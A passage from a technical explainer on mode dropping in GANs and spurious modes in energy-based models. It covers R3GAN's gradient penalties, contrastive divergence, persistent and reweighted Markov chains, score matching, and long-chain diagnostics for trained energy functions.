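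Minibatch discrimination was much less reliable in other settings. The full-size DCGAN found only 25 modes with it and 79 without it, even though it increased the discriminator from 4.3 million parameters to 48 million. On two-dimensional data, it improved coverage of a grid of Gaussians but worsened coverage of a ring. The developers of a competing method ran these tests and may have tuned minibatch discrimination less carefully, but the results suggest that it is sensitive to the set-up.

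In a test that Huang and colleagues cite, the simpler standard deviation raised the number of modes only from 857 to 881 and barely changed the KL. The effect may have been small because an average measure of spread gives little information about which modes are present. For example, a generator that never draws a 4 can still produce digits with a normal amount of variation.

### The pairing loss with two gradient penalties

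R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues published in January 2025, combines the pairing loss with two penalties on the discriminator:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\lVert\nabla_x a(x)\rVert^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\!\left[\lVert\nabla_x a(x)\rVert^2\right].$$

$R_1$ penalises steep scores at real images, and $R_2$ does the same at generated ones. The constant $\gamma$ sets their strength.

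Huang and colleagues proved that the pairing loss alone fails to converge for some data distributions, but that adding either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution. Even when the generator matches the data perfectly, a discriminator that still slopes will push the generated samples away from the data. WGAN-GP's penalty does not ensure convergence, because it favours a slope of 1 even when the generator is already correct.

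To separate the effects of the loss and the penalties, they trained the same small networks on StackedMNIST in four ways:

| Loss | Penalties | Modes found | KL | Effective modes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classic | $R_1$ | diverged | – | – |
| Pairing | $R_1$ | diverged | – | – |
| Classic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 | 396 |
| Pairing | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 | 925 |

With only $R_1$, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images for values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100. The convergence proof does not apply here because training starts far from the solution. Early generated images look nothing like the data, so a penalty at real images does little to control the discriminator's gradient at generated ones.

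The two stable runs show that stability alone does not prevent mode dropping. Training with the classic loss no longer diverged, but it still missed 307 modes. The same networks found those modes with the pairing loss, so neither a lack of capacity nor the continuity of the generator can explain why they were missing. This supports the argument that a single decision boundary causes GANs to drop modes.

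It does not prove that argument, because changing the loss also changes the size and direction of the gradients throughout training. The table reports only one result for each loss, with no measure of variation between runs, and results for standard GANs can vary greatly on this test. A single decision boundary may make mode dropping more likely, but it doesn't make it inevitable, because GANs trained with the classic loss can cover all 1,000 modes in other set-ups, including PacGAN.

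Huang and colleagues then trained larger, more modern networks with the pairing loss and both penalties, and compared them with published results:

| Model | Modes found | KL |
|---|---:|---:|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 |
| WGAN-GP | 959 | 0.73 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial score matching | 1,000 | 1.49 |
| VAEBM | 1,000 | 0.087 |
| Generator trained with an entropy term (Kumar and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.031 |
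| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 |

The networks and training differ from row to row, so this table is weaker evidence about causes than the controlled test. PacGAN's entry is also worse than the 1,000 modes and KL of 0.06 reported in its original paper. Adversarial score matching, which trains a noise-removing model with the help of a discriminator, produced every mode, but so unevenly that its KL matches that of a model producing only 225 modes equally often.

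On photographs of faces, R3GAN improved on StyleGAN2, lowering FID from 3.78 to 2.75 and raising recall from 0.43 to 0.49. Most of the improvement in FID came from the networks. In shorter training runs, changing the loss in a simplified StyleGAN2 lowered the FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and modernising the networks then lowered it to 7.05. On small ImageNet photographs, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, close to the 0.63 that many diffusion models reach. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

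For a new GAN, the pairing loss with both penalties is a reasonable first choice because it improved stability and coverage in the controlled test. PacGAN's change to the input layer is a low-compute option for a GAN that already trains stably. Unrolling is harder to justify for large networks because of the compute it requires.

### Variety within modes

A GAN can cover every mode and still produce little variety within each one, as Lin, Huang and Liu showed with their ring experiment. They found that R3GAN's loss still left samples bunched together within modes on simple two-dimensional distributions. On a grid of 25 Gaussians, a standard GAN had a recall of 0.95 but a coverage of only 0.22. Adding the $R_1$ penalty raised coverage to 0.31.

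Their remedy, pairing regularisation, is different from the pairing loss. The pairing loss compares generated images with real ones, whereas the regulariser links each generated image to the random input that produced it. For a batch of $B$ inputs and images, an extra network gives a score $\ell_{ij}$ to the match between image $i$ and input $j$. The generator and this network together minimise

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(\ell_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\ell_{ij})}.$$

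If the generator makes the same image from every input, the network can only guess, and its average loss is at least $\log B$, or 4.16 for a batch of 64. The generator can reduce the loss by making images from different inputs easier to tell apart.

The regulariser does not replace methods that prevent mode dropping. On a simple mixture of Gaussians, the regulariser alone reached a recall of 0.49 and left one mode uncovered, while the $R_1$ penalty alone reached a recall of 0.27. Together they reached a recall of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.86.

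On photographs, the regulariser helped less with data augmentation, which trains the discriminator on altered copies of the images to reduce overfitting. Without augmentation, the regulariser raised StyleGAN2's coverage on CIFAR-10 from 0.64 to 0.73, while recall stayed at 0.42. With augmentation, coverage rose only from 0.780 to 0.784. Lin, Huang and Liu argue that augmentation hides the underlying problem, but these scores are equally consistent with augmentation solving much of it.

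Mapping many inputs to one output is also not always a fault. If a generator takes 512 random numbers as input but only 100 of them affect the image, many different inputs give the same image, yet the distribution of images could still be perfect. Most users care more about the variety of the images, which coverage measures, than about whether each input has its own image.

FID can also hide a loss of variety. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *One Pass Is Not Enough*, StyleGAN-XL had the best FID, 1.86, but a recall of only 0.47. The diffusion model EDM had almost the same FID, 1.96, but covered more of the data, with a recall of 0.62.

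*One Pass Is Not Enough* also tests a change to the generator. StyleGAN2 uses a small network to turn random noise into a description of the image's style. The new version refines this description repeatedly instead of computing it in one pass. On photographs of animal faces, this raised one measure of variety, recall, from 0.51 to 0.57, but another, coverage, stayed at about 0.83. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, recall fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67, and coverage again hardly changed.

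## Training an energy-based model without leaving spurious modes

Training can correct a spurious mode only if negative samples land in it. Most methods for correcting spurious modes therefore change how training obtains these samples, and several recent ones use no Markov chains.

### What the exact gradient would do

Suppose all the data lie in one well of the energy function, and the model has a second well, equally deep and wide, that contains no data. Each well holds half of the model's probability, so the forward KL is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Let $b$ be a parameter that raises the energy of the whole second well, starting at zero. The well's share of the probability is then $s = 1/(1+e^b)$. The positive phase has no examples there, so with a learning rate $\eta$, each step of exact training changes $b$ by

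$$\Delta b = \eta\,s = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{b}}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the spurious share falls from 50% to 1% after about 1,000 steps, and to 0.1% after about 10,000. The decline never stops, but it slows as the well shrinks because fewer fair samples land there. Forward KL penalizes spurious modes only modestly, but the penalty is enough to remove them when the gradient is exact.

### Contrastive divergence

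Computing this gradient accurately would mean running new Markov chains to equilibrium before every update, which is far too slow. Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence takes a shortcut:

1. Copy a batch of training examples.
2. Run a Markov chain from each copy for $k$ steps.
3. Lower the energy of the original examples and raise the energy of the points where the chains stopped.

*Confronting the Partition Function* suggests running the chains for 1 to 20 steps when training a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), an early energy-based model with binary units, on small image patches. Starting the chains from data takes no extra computation. Once the model has learned something, the data are also close to its own distribution, so the chains need fewer steps to reach it. *Some investigations into energy-based models* (Tieleman, 2007) adds that training can tolerate a rather poor gradient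 estimate if it points in roughly the right direction.

However, an estimate can point in roughly the right direction and still contain almost no information about a spurious mode. If the barrier between the wells in the two-well example is 10 energy units high, the density at its top is $e^{-10}$ times the density at the bottom of a well. A chain then needs on the order of $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) steps to cross, and more if its steps are small. A 20-step chain that starts at the data has roughly a 0.1% chance of reaching the other well. At the start of training, the exact gradient raises $b$ by $0.5\,\eta$ per update, whereas contrastive divergence raises it by about $0.0009\,\eta$, about 550 times less. With a barrier of 20, the chance of crossing falls to about 4 in 100 million, so training would practically never correct the spurious mode.

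A long distance between modes has a similar effect. For models with binary units, the number of units that differ between two modes is a better measure of distance than straight-line distance. The usual sampler for these models can flip any one unit, but it cannot flip all of them together.

Contrastive divergence has other biases, which seem to matter less. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton found in 2005 that it settles on slightly different parameters from maximum likelihood, and suggested using it before a more accurate training method. Tieleman showed that its update is not the gradient of any function, so in principle training could cycle forever, although this is not a serious problem in practice. Its estimates also vary less between batches than those from exact sampling, because both phases use the same training examples. Smooth training is therefore poor evidence that the model has no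 spurious modes.

### Starting the chains from noise

Chains that start from random noise can reach wells that chains started from the data miss. In the two-well example, about half of the noise-started chains would begin on the spurious well's side of the barrier, so training would start correcting that well immediately. Many image models use short chains started from noise, but the energy function can then learn to compensate for the chains' errors.

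In *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models*, Kim and Ye (2022) demonstrated this with data from two equal Gaussians, centred at $-0.5$ and $0.5$ with standard deviations of 0.05. They trained a network with 40-step chains whose starting points were spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. By the end, the chains' samples matched the data, so the two phases cancelled and training settled. But the energy function gave one mode a much higher density than the other, and gave much of the empty region a higher density than half of the region containing data.

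Kim and Ye trace this to two causes, one of which is poor mixing. A short chain usually ends in the mode whose slope it started on, so the share of samples in each mode depends on how many chains start on its slopes and hardly at all on its probability. The model can therefore produce samples from the right modes but in the wrong proportions.

The other cause is a common change to Langevin dynamics. To make short chains move faster, researchers often use a larger gradient step than the amount of noise justifies. If the ratio of the two is $\rho$ times its correct value, a long chain converges to a density proportional to $\exp(-\rho E_\theta(x))$, which is more sharply peaked than the model's own. Training can compensate by learning a density that is too broad:

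$$p_\theta(x) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x)^{1/\rho}.$$

Kim and Ye used $\rho = 10$, which multiplies the standard deviation of a Gaussian mode by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, typical samples from the broader Gaussian would lie about 3.2 times as far from the centre as the data, so the model would place almost none of its probability where the data are. Samples from the modified chain would still look right, however. The FID of Lee and colleagues calls for the same caution because they also tune the step size and noise separately.

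Random starting points in a high-dimensional space also fall within a narrow range of distances from the centre. If each of 3,072 pixel values is uniform between $-1$ and 1, nearly every starting image lies between 31 and 33 units from the centre, although the corners of the space are 55 units away. Training shapes the energy along the routes from this thin shell to the data and may get no negative samples anywhere else.

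Kim and Ye replace the chains with a set of points, optimise the points to divide the model's high-probability region evenly, and then estimate the negative phase by numerical integration. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, this made the energy function much better at detecting images that came from other sources, which is indirect evidence of fewer spurious modes.

### Persistent chains

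Persistent contrastive divergence starts each update's chains where the previous update left them and never restarts them. If the parameters change only slightly between updates, samples from the old model are nearly fair samples from the new one. Each update takes about as much computation as in contrastive divergence, but storing the chains takes extra memory.

Persistent chains help because their steps accumulate across updates. Crossing the barrier of 10 takes about 22,000 steps, which one chain completes in 1,100 updates at 20 steps per update. With 100 chains, one should cross about every 11 updates. A chain that reaches the spurious well stays there, and each update raises the energy beneath it until it can leave. But with a barrier of 20, the first of the 100 chains would take about 240,000 updates to cross. *Confronting the Partition Function* says persistent chains are considerably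 more resistant to spurious modes than contrastive divergence, and cites a comparison in which they gave RBMs the best likelihood on test data.

Image models often use a related technique called a replay buffer, which stores past samples and uses them, along with some fresh noise, to start new chains. In Kim and Ye's experiment, the energy function had the same errors with the buffer as before, because the stored samples came to match the data and each chain stayed in the mode where it started.

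Persistent chains also fail if the model changes faster than they can follow. Hnybida and Verret (2026), in *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models*, analyse a model with one Gaussian well at position $\theta$. If $u$ is the average position of the chains and $\theta^*$ is the mean of the data, then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\mu(u-\theta), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta(u-\theta^*),$$

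where $\mu$ is the speed of the chains and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Combining the two equations gives

$$\frac{d^2u}{dt^2} + \mu\frac{du}{dt} + \mu\eta(u-\theta^*) = 0,$$

which describes a damped oscillator. It swings back and forth around the data whenever $\eta > \mu/4$. In Hnybida and Verret's simulations, the model oscillated when the two speeds were equal and moved directly to the data when the chains were ten times as fast.

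They also prove that the bias from using lagging chains equals the excess work of the corresponding physical process, which is the energy it wastes by moving too quickly. From this they derive learning-rate schedules that minimise the excess work in a fixed time. Their example has only one mode. With several modes, the chains' effective speed depends on how often they cross barriers, so the learning rate would have to be far lower.

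One sign of this problem during training is that samples vary more between updates than between chains. A model of handwritten digits might produce only 7s at one step, then only 9s after the negative phase has raised the energy of the 7s. Samples from the training chains can also make a model look better than it is, because several recent versions of the model have shaped them. *Confronting the Partition Function* therefore recommends starting new chains from random points to evaluate a finished model.

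### Fast weights and tempering

Fast weights deliberately push chains out of the modes they occupy. During training, the method replaces the parameters with a sum,

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{slow}} + \theta_{\text{fast}}.$$

The fast weights have a much larger learning rate and decay quickly towards zero. Suppose the data are split equally between two modes, but all the chains are in one of them. If each update raises that mode's energy by 0.5 units through the fast weights, and the fast weights lose 5% of their size per update, the total rise approaches $0.5/0.05 = 10$ units. After 20 updates, the rise has lowered a 10-unit barrier to about 3.6 units, which a chain can cross in tens of steps.

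Fast weights require a second copy of the parameters, and the chains temporarily sample from an altered model. They speed up mixing only during training, while they are being updated. They are less useful for finding a spurious mode that no chain has reached. If the chains already match the data, the positive and negative phases cancel for the fast weights too, and only random differences between batches can push the chains elsewhere.

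Parallel tempering instead runs additional chains at higher temperatures. A chain at temperature $T$ uses the energy $E/T$, so at $T=5$ a barrier of 10 becomes a barrier of 2, and the time to cross it falls from the order of 22,000 steps to the order of 7. Chains at different temperatures occasionally exchange positions, with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left[\left(\frac{1}{T_i}-\frac{1}{T_j}\right)(E_i-E_j)\right]\right\}.$$

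For example, if a chain at $T=1$ has an energy of 1 and a chain at $T=2$ has an energy of 3, they swap positions with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. Through such swaps, the chain at $T=1$ can reach a distant mode without crossing the barrier itself.

Tempering takes a lot of computation in high dimensions because chains at different temperatures have very different energies and rarely exchange positions. In a Gaussian well with $d$ dimensions, neighbouring temperatures can differ by only a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image this is 2.6%, so reaching $T=5$ takes roughly 60 temperatures, each with its own chains.

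### How persistent chains can lose a mode

Carbone, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality*, show that persistent chains can make an energy-based model drop a mode. They consider two modes so far apart that no chain crosses between them. A single parameter $z$ raises the energy of the second mode. If $q_{\text{chains}}$ and $q_{\text{data}}$ are the shares of the chains and the data in that mode, training changes $z$ at the rate

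$$\frac{dz}{dt} = q_{\text{chains}} - q_{\text{data}}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $z$, so training does not stop when the model is correct. Suppose the second mode contains 25% of the data but half of the chains, and the model starts with equal weights. Then $z$ rises at a constant rate of 0.25. The model has the right weights when $z = \log 3 \approx 1.1$, but $z$ keeps rising. When it reaches 10, the second mode has less than one part in 20,000 of the model's probability.

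Eventually, the second mode's energy becomes so high that its chains escape to the first mode. The drift then reverses, and the model loses the first mode instead. Carbone and colleagues observed this alternation in a simulation. It resembles the behavior of the GAN that moved around eight Gaussians without covering them all, although here the cause is slow mixing and there is no generator.

Starting the chains at training examples does not solve the problem. If each mode has exactly the same share of the chains as of the data, $z$ never changes, and the model keeps whatever weights it started with. If 1,024 chains are drawn at random from the data, the fraction that start in a 25% mode is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points, so the drift is slower but nothing stops it.

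The reputation of energy-based models for covering every mode therefore depends on accurate negative samples.

### Reweighting the chains

Carbone and colleagues correct this bias with the Jarzynski equality, a result from physics that relates the partition functions of two distributions to the work done in changing one into the other. They give each chain, or "walker", a log-weight $A$ that records how the model has changed along its path. The algorithm works as follows:

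1. Draw $N$ walkers from a simple initial model and set every $A$ to zero.
2. Compute the negative phase as a weighted average over the walkers, with weights proportional to $e^A$.
3. Update the model's parameters.
4. Move each walker by one Langevin step, using the energy from before the update, and adjust its weight.
5. If the weights become too uneven, draw a new set of $N$ walkers with probabilities proportional to the weights, and reset every $A$ to zero.

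If $E_k$ is the energy function at step $k$, $X_k$ is the walker's position and $h$ is the step size, the adjustment is

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{k+1} &= A_k + \alpha_k(X_k, X_{k+1}) - \alpha_{k+1}(X_{k+1}, X_k), \\
\alpha_k(x,y) &= E_k(x) + \tfrac12 (y-x)\cdot\nabla E_k(x) + \tfrac{h}{4}\lVert\nabla E_k(x)\rVert^2.
\end{aligned}$$

For a walker that stays in place, the log-weight changes by $E_k(X)-E_{k+1}(X)$. If an update raises the energy of a whole mode by $\log 2$, the weights of the walkers there halve. The weights therefore reflect a change that does not affect the Langevin steps within the mode. The other terms correct the error from finite step size.

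In the two-mode example, the weighted share of walkers in the second mode now falls as $z$ rises. With equal numbers of walkers in the two modes, training stops at $z = \log 3$, the correct value. Carbone and colleagues prove that the weighted average is exact with infinitely many walkers, even if they never cross between modes. The average of $e^A$ also estimates the partition function, so one can track the likelihood during training.

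The test used two Gaussians in 50 dimensions, centred 16 units apart and holding 25% and 75% of the data. Contrastive divergence, persistent chains and the reweighted method all found the right positions, but only the reweighted method learned the right proportions. Persistent chains lost modes, and contrastive divergence learned inaccurate proportions.

A second test used 5,600 images of the digit 2, 2,800 of the digit 3 and 1,400 of the digit 6, which gives weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Carbone and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 1,024 walkers and used a classifier to count each digit among the generated images. Both persistent chains and the reweighted method produced all three digits with reasonable quality, but only the reweighted method recovered their proportions accurately. This is good evidence that the reweighted method corrects mode weights, but the comparison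 covers only the three known digits, so it doesn't test for spurious modes.

On CIFAR-10, the best reweighted version had an FID of 30.2, compared with 38.3 for ordinary persistent chains and 36.4 for persistent chains with data augmentation. Reweighting increased training time only slightly, from 34 hours to about 36.

Keeping enough useful walkers is harder. If half have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is 51% of the total. Drawing a new set corrects this but can lose rare modes. With 1,024 walkers and independent draws, a mode holding 0.1% of the weight has a 36% chance of receiving none. Carbone and colleagues therefore advise against redrawing early in training, and they obtained more stable results with evenly spaced draws. The weights also cannot correct a spurious mode that contains no walkers, so the initial set must be broad enough to reach it.

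### Shorter and faster sampling

Lee and colleagues keep short chains with a replay buffer but make the sampling problem easier. An existing image encoder compresses each picture from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, and the chains run in this smaller space. Lee and colleagues also add a loss that trains the sampler to match the energy function. If $q_\theta$ is the distribution of samples after a short chain, the loss is

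$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}[E(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}[\log q_\theta(x)].$$

Its first term moves samples towards low energy, and its second encourages variety. Apart from a constant, the two terms add up to the reverse KL from the samples to the model. The gradient passes through the chain's steps, while the energy function that scores the final samples stays fixed.

Another addition trains the model to represent real images similarly to an existing vision model. This lowered the FID of one of the smaller versions from 42.8 to 19.9. Doing the same for negative samples gave a worse FID of 36.6, perhaps because it pulled them towards the data while the main loss pushed them away. FID measures only samples that the chains reach, but Lee and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution detection.

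Kubo and Goto (2026), in *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation*, replace the Markov chain with a sampler that updates all the binary units in parallel. The sampler effectively runs at an unknown temperature, so the method estimates it and adjusts the model to match. On ten random models with 15 units each, the average KL from the samples to the model was 0.07, compared with 0.09 for Gibbs sampling, a standard Markov chain method. The new sampler was also orders of magnitude faster.

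Models this small allow an exact comparison, since 15 binary units have only 32,768 possible states. But the score is a reverse KL, so an otherwise perfect sampler that missed modes holding 7% of the probability would also score about 0.07. A good score therefore does not guarantee that the negative phase will reach every spurious mode.

### What score matching cannot see

Score matching avoids sampling by learning the slope of the log-density, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, known as the score. It minimises the Fisher divergence,

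$$F = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\lVert\nabla_x\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right].$$

The partition function drops out, as in Langevin dynamics, and integration by parts removes the unknown data score, leaving

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\tfrac12\lVert\nabla_x E_\theta(x)\rVert^2-\nabla_x^2 E_\theta(x)\right]+\text{constant},$$

where $\nabla_x^2$ is the sum of the second derivatives. Training can estimate this average directly from data.

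However, *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) explains that score matching cannot determine the relative weights of completely separate modes. Like Langevin dynamics, score matching uses only slopes, which do not depend on the weights. If a little probability connects the modes, the slope between them does determine their weights in theory, but the training set may have no examples in that region. As a workaround, the paper suggests dividing the data into clusters, training a model on each and weighting each model by the number of examples in its cluster.

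The signal can be very weak. Suppose the data are split equally between two Gaussians centred at $-5$ and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, but the model gives one of them 80% of the probability. The forward KL is then 0.22, while the Fisher divergence is only about 0.000003.

Spurious modes are even harder to detect with score matching, because the Fisher divergence compares slopes only where there are data. In the example with one real well and one spurious well, a model with the correct slope throughout the real well has a Fisher divergence near zero, even if half of its probability is in the spurious one.

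Contrastive divergence has a similar weakness. Carbone and colleagues show that when its Markov chains restart very frequently, the update becomes proportional to the gradient of the Fisher divergence. The update then depends on little more than the slope of the energy around each training example.

Diffusion models also learn scores, but at many levels of added noise. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why these models can still generate modes in the right proportions. Noise makes the modes overlap, so the scores between them become informative about those proportions. In the example above, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 raises the Fisher divergence to about 0.003, roughly a thousand times its previous value.

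Dennehy and colleagues measure this effect with a sensitivity index, $L$. For a mixture with true weight $\gamma^*$ and learned weight $\gamma$,

$$(\gamma-\gamma^*)^2 \le \frac{\ell}{L},$$

where $\ell$ is the score-matching loss averaged over noise levels. A small loss guarantees accurate weights only if $L$ is large enough, and a poor choice of noise levels can make $L$ small.

This result applies to samples that pass through all the noise levels and does not ensure that the energy function for clean data is correct. At the final level, where the modes no longer overlap, the energy can still be off by a different constant in each mode. A model can therefore generate modes in the right proportions through gradual denoising while its final energy function gives the wrong proportions.

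### Training energies by classification

Some recent methods recover the missing constants by training the energy function as a classifier. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, add different amounts of noise to training examples and ask the model which noise level produced each result. For $N$ levels, the loss is

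$$L_{\text{clf}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_i}\!\left[\log\frac{p_i^\theta(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j^\theta(x)}\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the data distribution at noise level $i$ and $p_i^\theta$ is the model's estimate of it. The network learns an adjustable constant for each level, so training does not need to compute the partition functions.

Comparing noise levels makes the loss sensitive to mode weights. Suppose the model gives a clean mode twice its proper weight but has the right density at a higher noise level. For any point in that mode, it overestimates the odds that the point is clean by a factor of two, which increases the classification loss. The noisy samples also act as negative examples. If some land in a spurious mode of the clean energy function, the model wrongly classifies them as clean, and training raises the energy there.

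Classification alone determines only the ratios between densities at different noise levels, because multiplying all the densities by the same function of $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. OuYang and colleagues therefore combine classification with score matching and prove that the true densities are the only solution to the combined problem. They also compared learned energies with the exact ones for Gaussian mixtures, a test that can reveal incorrect mode weights. In high dimensions, however, a spurious mode could still remain in a region that no noisy sample reaches.

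Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, argue that comparing only positions can fail because it requires evidence from the empty gaps between modes, and that comparing only noise levels works poorly when the data and the noise barely overlap. Their method changes the position and noise level of a noisy example together, then trains a classifier to tell the original from the changed version. In the most successful version, the model's score guides the change so that the new point stays in a region of high probability.

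They tested this on a mixture of 100 Gaussians centred on images of handwritten digits, for which they could calculate the true density:

| Training method | Error in log-density (LogMSE) | Seconds per step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score matching across noise levels | 16.4 | 0.70 |
| Classification between noise levels | 12.4 | 0.39 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 4.8 | 0.36 |
| Dual score matching | 3.7 | 0.70 |

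Dual score matching learns how the log-density changes with both position and noise. It was more accurate but took about twice as long per step, because it differentiates through the network twice. Yu and colleagues' method achieves most of the same improvement without the extra time.

Yu and colleagues combined their method with score matching and reached a negative log-likelihood of 2.94 bits per dimension on small ImageNet photographs, compared with 3.36 for dual score matching. This is weak evidence about whether the model has spurious modes, because a spurious mode with half of the model's probability would add only 0.00008 bits per dimension. The likelihood also depends on an estimate of the partition function, which may leave out a spurious mode that the method used to estimate it never samples.

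Their experiments with molecules test this more directly. They ran Langevin dynamics on the final energy function for two simplified molecules, with 15 and 30 dimensions, and compared the samples with reference data. A spurious mode would appear as extra density if the chains reached it and it remained visible in the two dimensions compared. For the larger molecule, the method combined with score matching was about as accurate as an earlier approach and took roughly half as much computation to train. Yu and colleagues caution that classification can produce accurate energies but less accurate slopes, so errors in these samples may come from the slopes, which guide the chains, even when the energies are right.

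## Testing a trained energy function with Markov chains

An energy function can assign most of its probability to images unlike the data even when training ends with good samples and a steady loss. The most direct check is to run Markov chains on it after training, for far longer than training did. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020) ran long chains on several image models and found that realistic short-run samples turned into garish, unrealistic images.

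### How to run the test

1. Freeze the model's parameters.
2. Start one set of chains from random noise and another from held-out data, meaning examples not used in training.
3. Run both sets far beyond the training length with a Metropolis correction, saving samples at, for example, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps.
4. Compare the energies and the samples at each point with those of other held-out data.
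5. Repeat with parallel tempering or with many more starting points.

The Metropolis correction removes the error that comes from a finite step size. A chain at $x$ proposes a new point $y$ by taking one Langevin step, and moves there with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\exp(-E(y))\,g(x\mid y)}{\exp(-E(x))\,g(y\mid x)}\right\},$$

where $g(y\mid x)$ is the density of proposing $y$ from $x$. Otherwise it stays at $x$. The partition function cancels. Without the correction, a perfect model can seem faulty. In a Gaussian well whose standard deviation equals the step size $\epsilon$, uncorrected samples have a variance one third too large. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, this makes their average energy 512 units too high.

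The acceptance rate also needs checking, because a chain that rejects nearly every proposal barely moves from its starting image. If that image is a real photograph, the chain's samples will look realistic even if the energy function is poor.

Many image samplers use a gradient step $\eta$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ that do not match. With small steps, such a chain samples from a density proportional to $\exp(-E(x)/T)$, where

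$$T = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}.$$

The test therefore has to specify which density it concerns, $\exp(-E)$ or $\exp(-E/T)$, and use the same one in the Metropolis correction.

If the model is correct, its samples have the same average energy as held-out data. Training data are a poor reference because an overfitted model may give them unusually low energies. A classifier can count the known modes among the samples. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane, in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, also mix 1,000 generated samples with 1,000 real ones and check how often a sample's nearest neighbour comes from its own set. This should happen about half the time. As a rough measure of variety, they compress the samples with gzip, since repetitive samples produce a smaller file.

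The two sets of chains can give these results:

| Chains from held-out data | Chains from noise | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Drift to unrealistic samples | Any result | The energy function is wrong around the data |
| Stay realistic | Settle on unrealistic samples | There is probably a spurious mode, of unknown weight |
| Stay realistic | Keep changing, at higher energies than the data | The chains from noise need more steps |
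| Stay realistic | Become realistic, in the wrong proportions | The mode weights are wrong, or the chains have not mixed |
| Stay realistic | Become realistic, in the right proportions | The test found no error |

### Why drift is stronger evidence than stability

If the model matches the data distribution exactly, held-out examples are fair samples from the model. A correct Markov chain started from those examples changes individual samples but leaves their overall distribution the same at every step, even if it never crosses between modes. If their distribution drifts away from the data, the model must be wrong.

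Stability is much weaker evidence. Suppose a spurious mode holds half of the model's probability, but a barrier of 20 energy units separates it from the data. If 1,000 chains start from data and run for 100,000 steps each, the chance that any of them crosses is only about 19%.

Chains started from noise may reach a spurious mode quickly, but how often they reach it does not measure its weight, the share of the model's probability it holds. If 100 chains find no spurious mode, probably fewer than 3% of random starts lead to one. A mode that so few starts reach could still hold half of the probability. Parallel tempering can estimate these weights only if the chains at the model's own temperature visit each mode many times.

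Comparing chains started from noise with chains started from data helps to detect poor mixing. If the two sets settle on different distributions, at least one has not converged. Agreement does not prove convergence, because both sets may have missed the same mode. *Confronting the Partition Function* notes that there is no known formal test of whether chains mix successfully during training.

The chains have to be new because training repeatedly raised the energy at the old chains' positions, which pushed them out of modes where they would otherwise have stayed. Some of the old chains' variety therefore comes from parameter changes, which stop when the model is frozen. The old chains have also taken far more steps than a new chain. A persistent chain that takes 20 steps in each of 50,000 updates has taken a million steps by the end of training.

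Decelle and colleagues showed how much fresh chains can reveal. They trained RBMs on handwritten digits, using 10 sampling steps per update but starting the training chains in different places. They then started new chains from noise and ran them for up to 100,000 steps:

| Start of the training chains | Samples from fresh chains |
|---|---|
| Training examples | No recognisable digits at any length |
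| Where the previous update left them | Digits, but only after very long runs, with somewhat too many 0s |
| Random noise | Digits after 10 steps, but too many 1s in long runs |

A test that stopped after 10 steps would have favoured the model trained from noise, which had a very poor log-likelihood. The model trained from data had a higher log-likelihood but could not generate a digit from scratch.

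Decelle and colleagues explain these results by comparing the number of steps the Markov chains run during training with the mixing time. If the chains have time to mix, the model's long-run samples resemble the data. Because mixing slows as a model learns, a number of steps that is enough early in training can later be too few. They found similar behaviour on nine datasets, including faces and human genomes.

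### Energy difference and convergence

Nijkamp and colleagues describe training along two axes. One is the difference between the average energies of the data and of the training chain's samples,

$$d = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[E_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim s}[E_\theta(x)],$$

where $s$ is the distribution of those samples. The other is whether the chain has converged, so that $s$ is close to the model's own distribution $p_\theta$.

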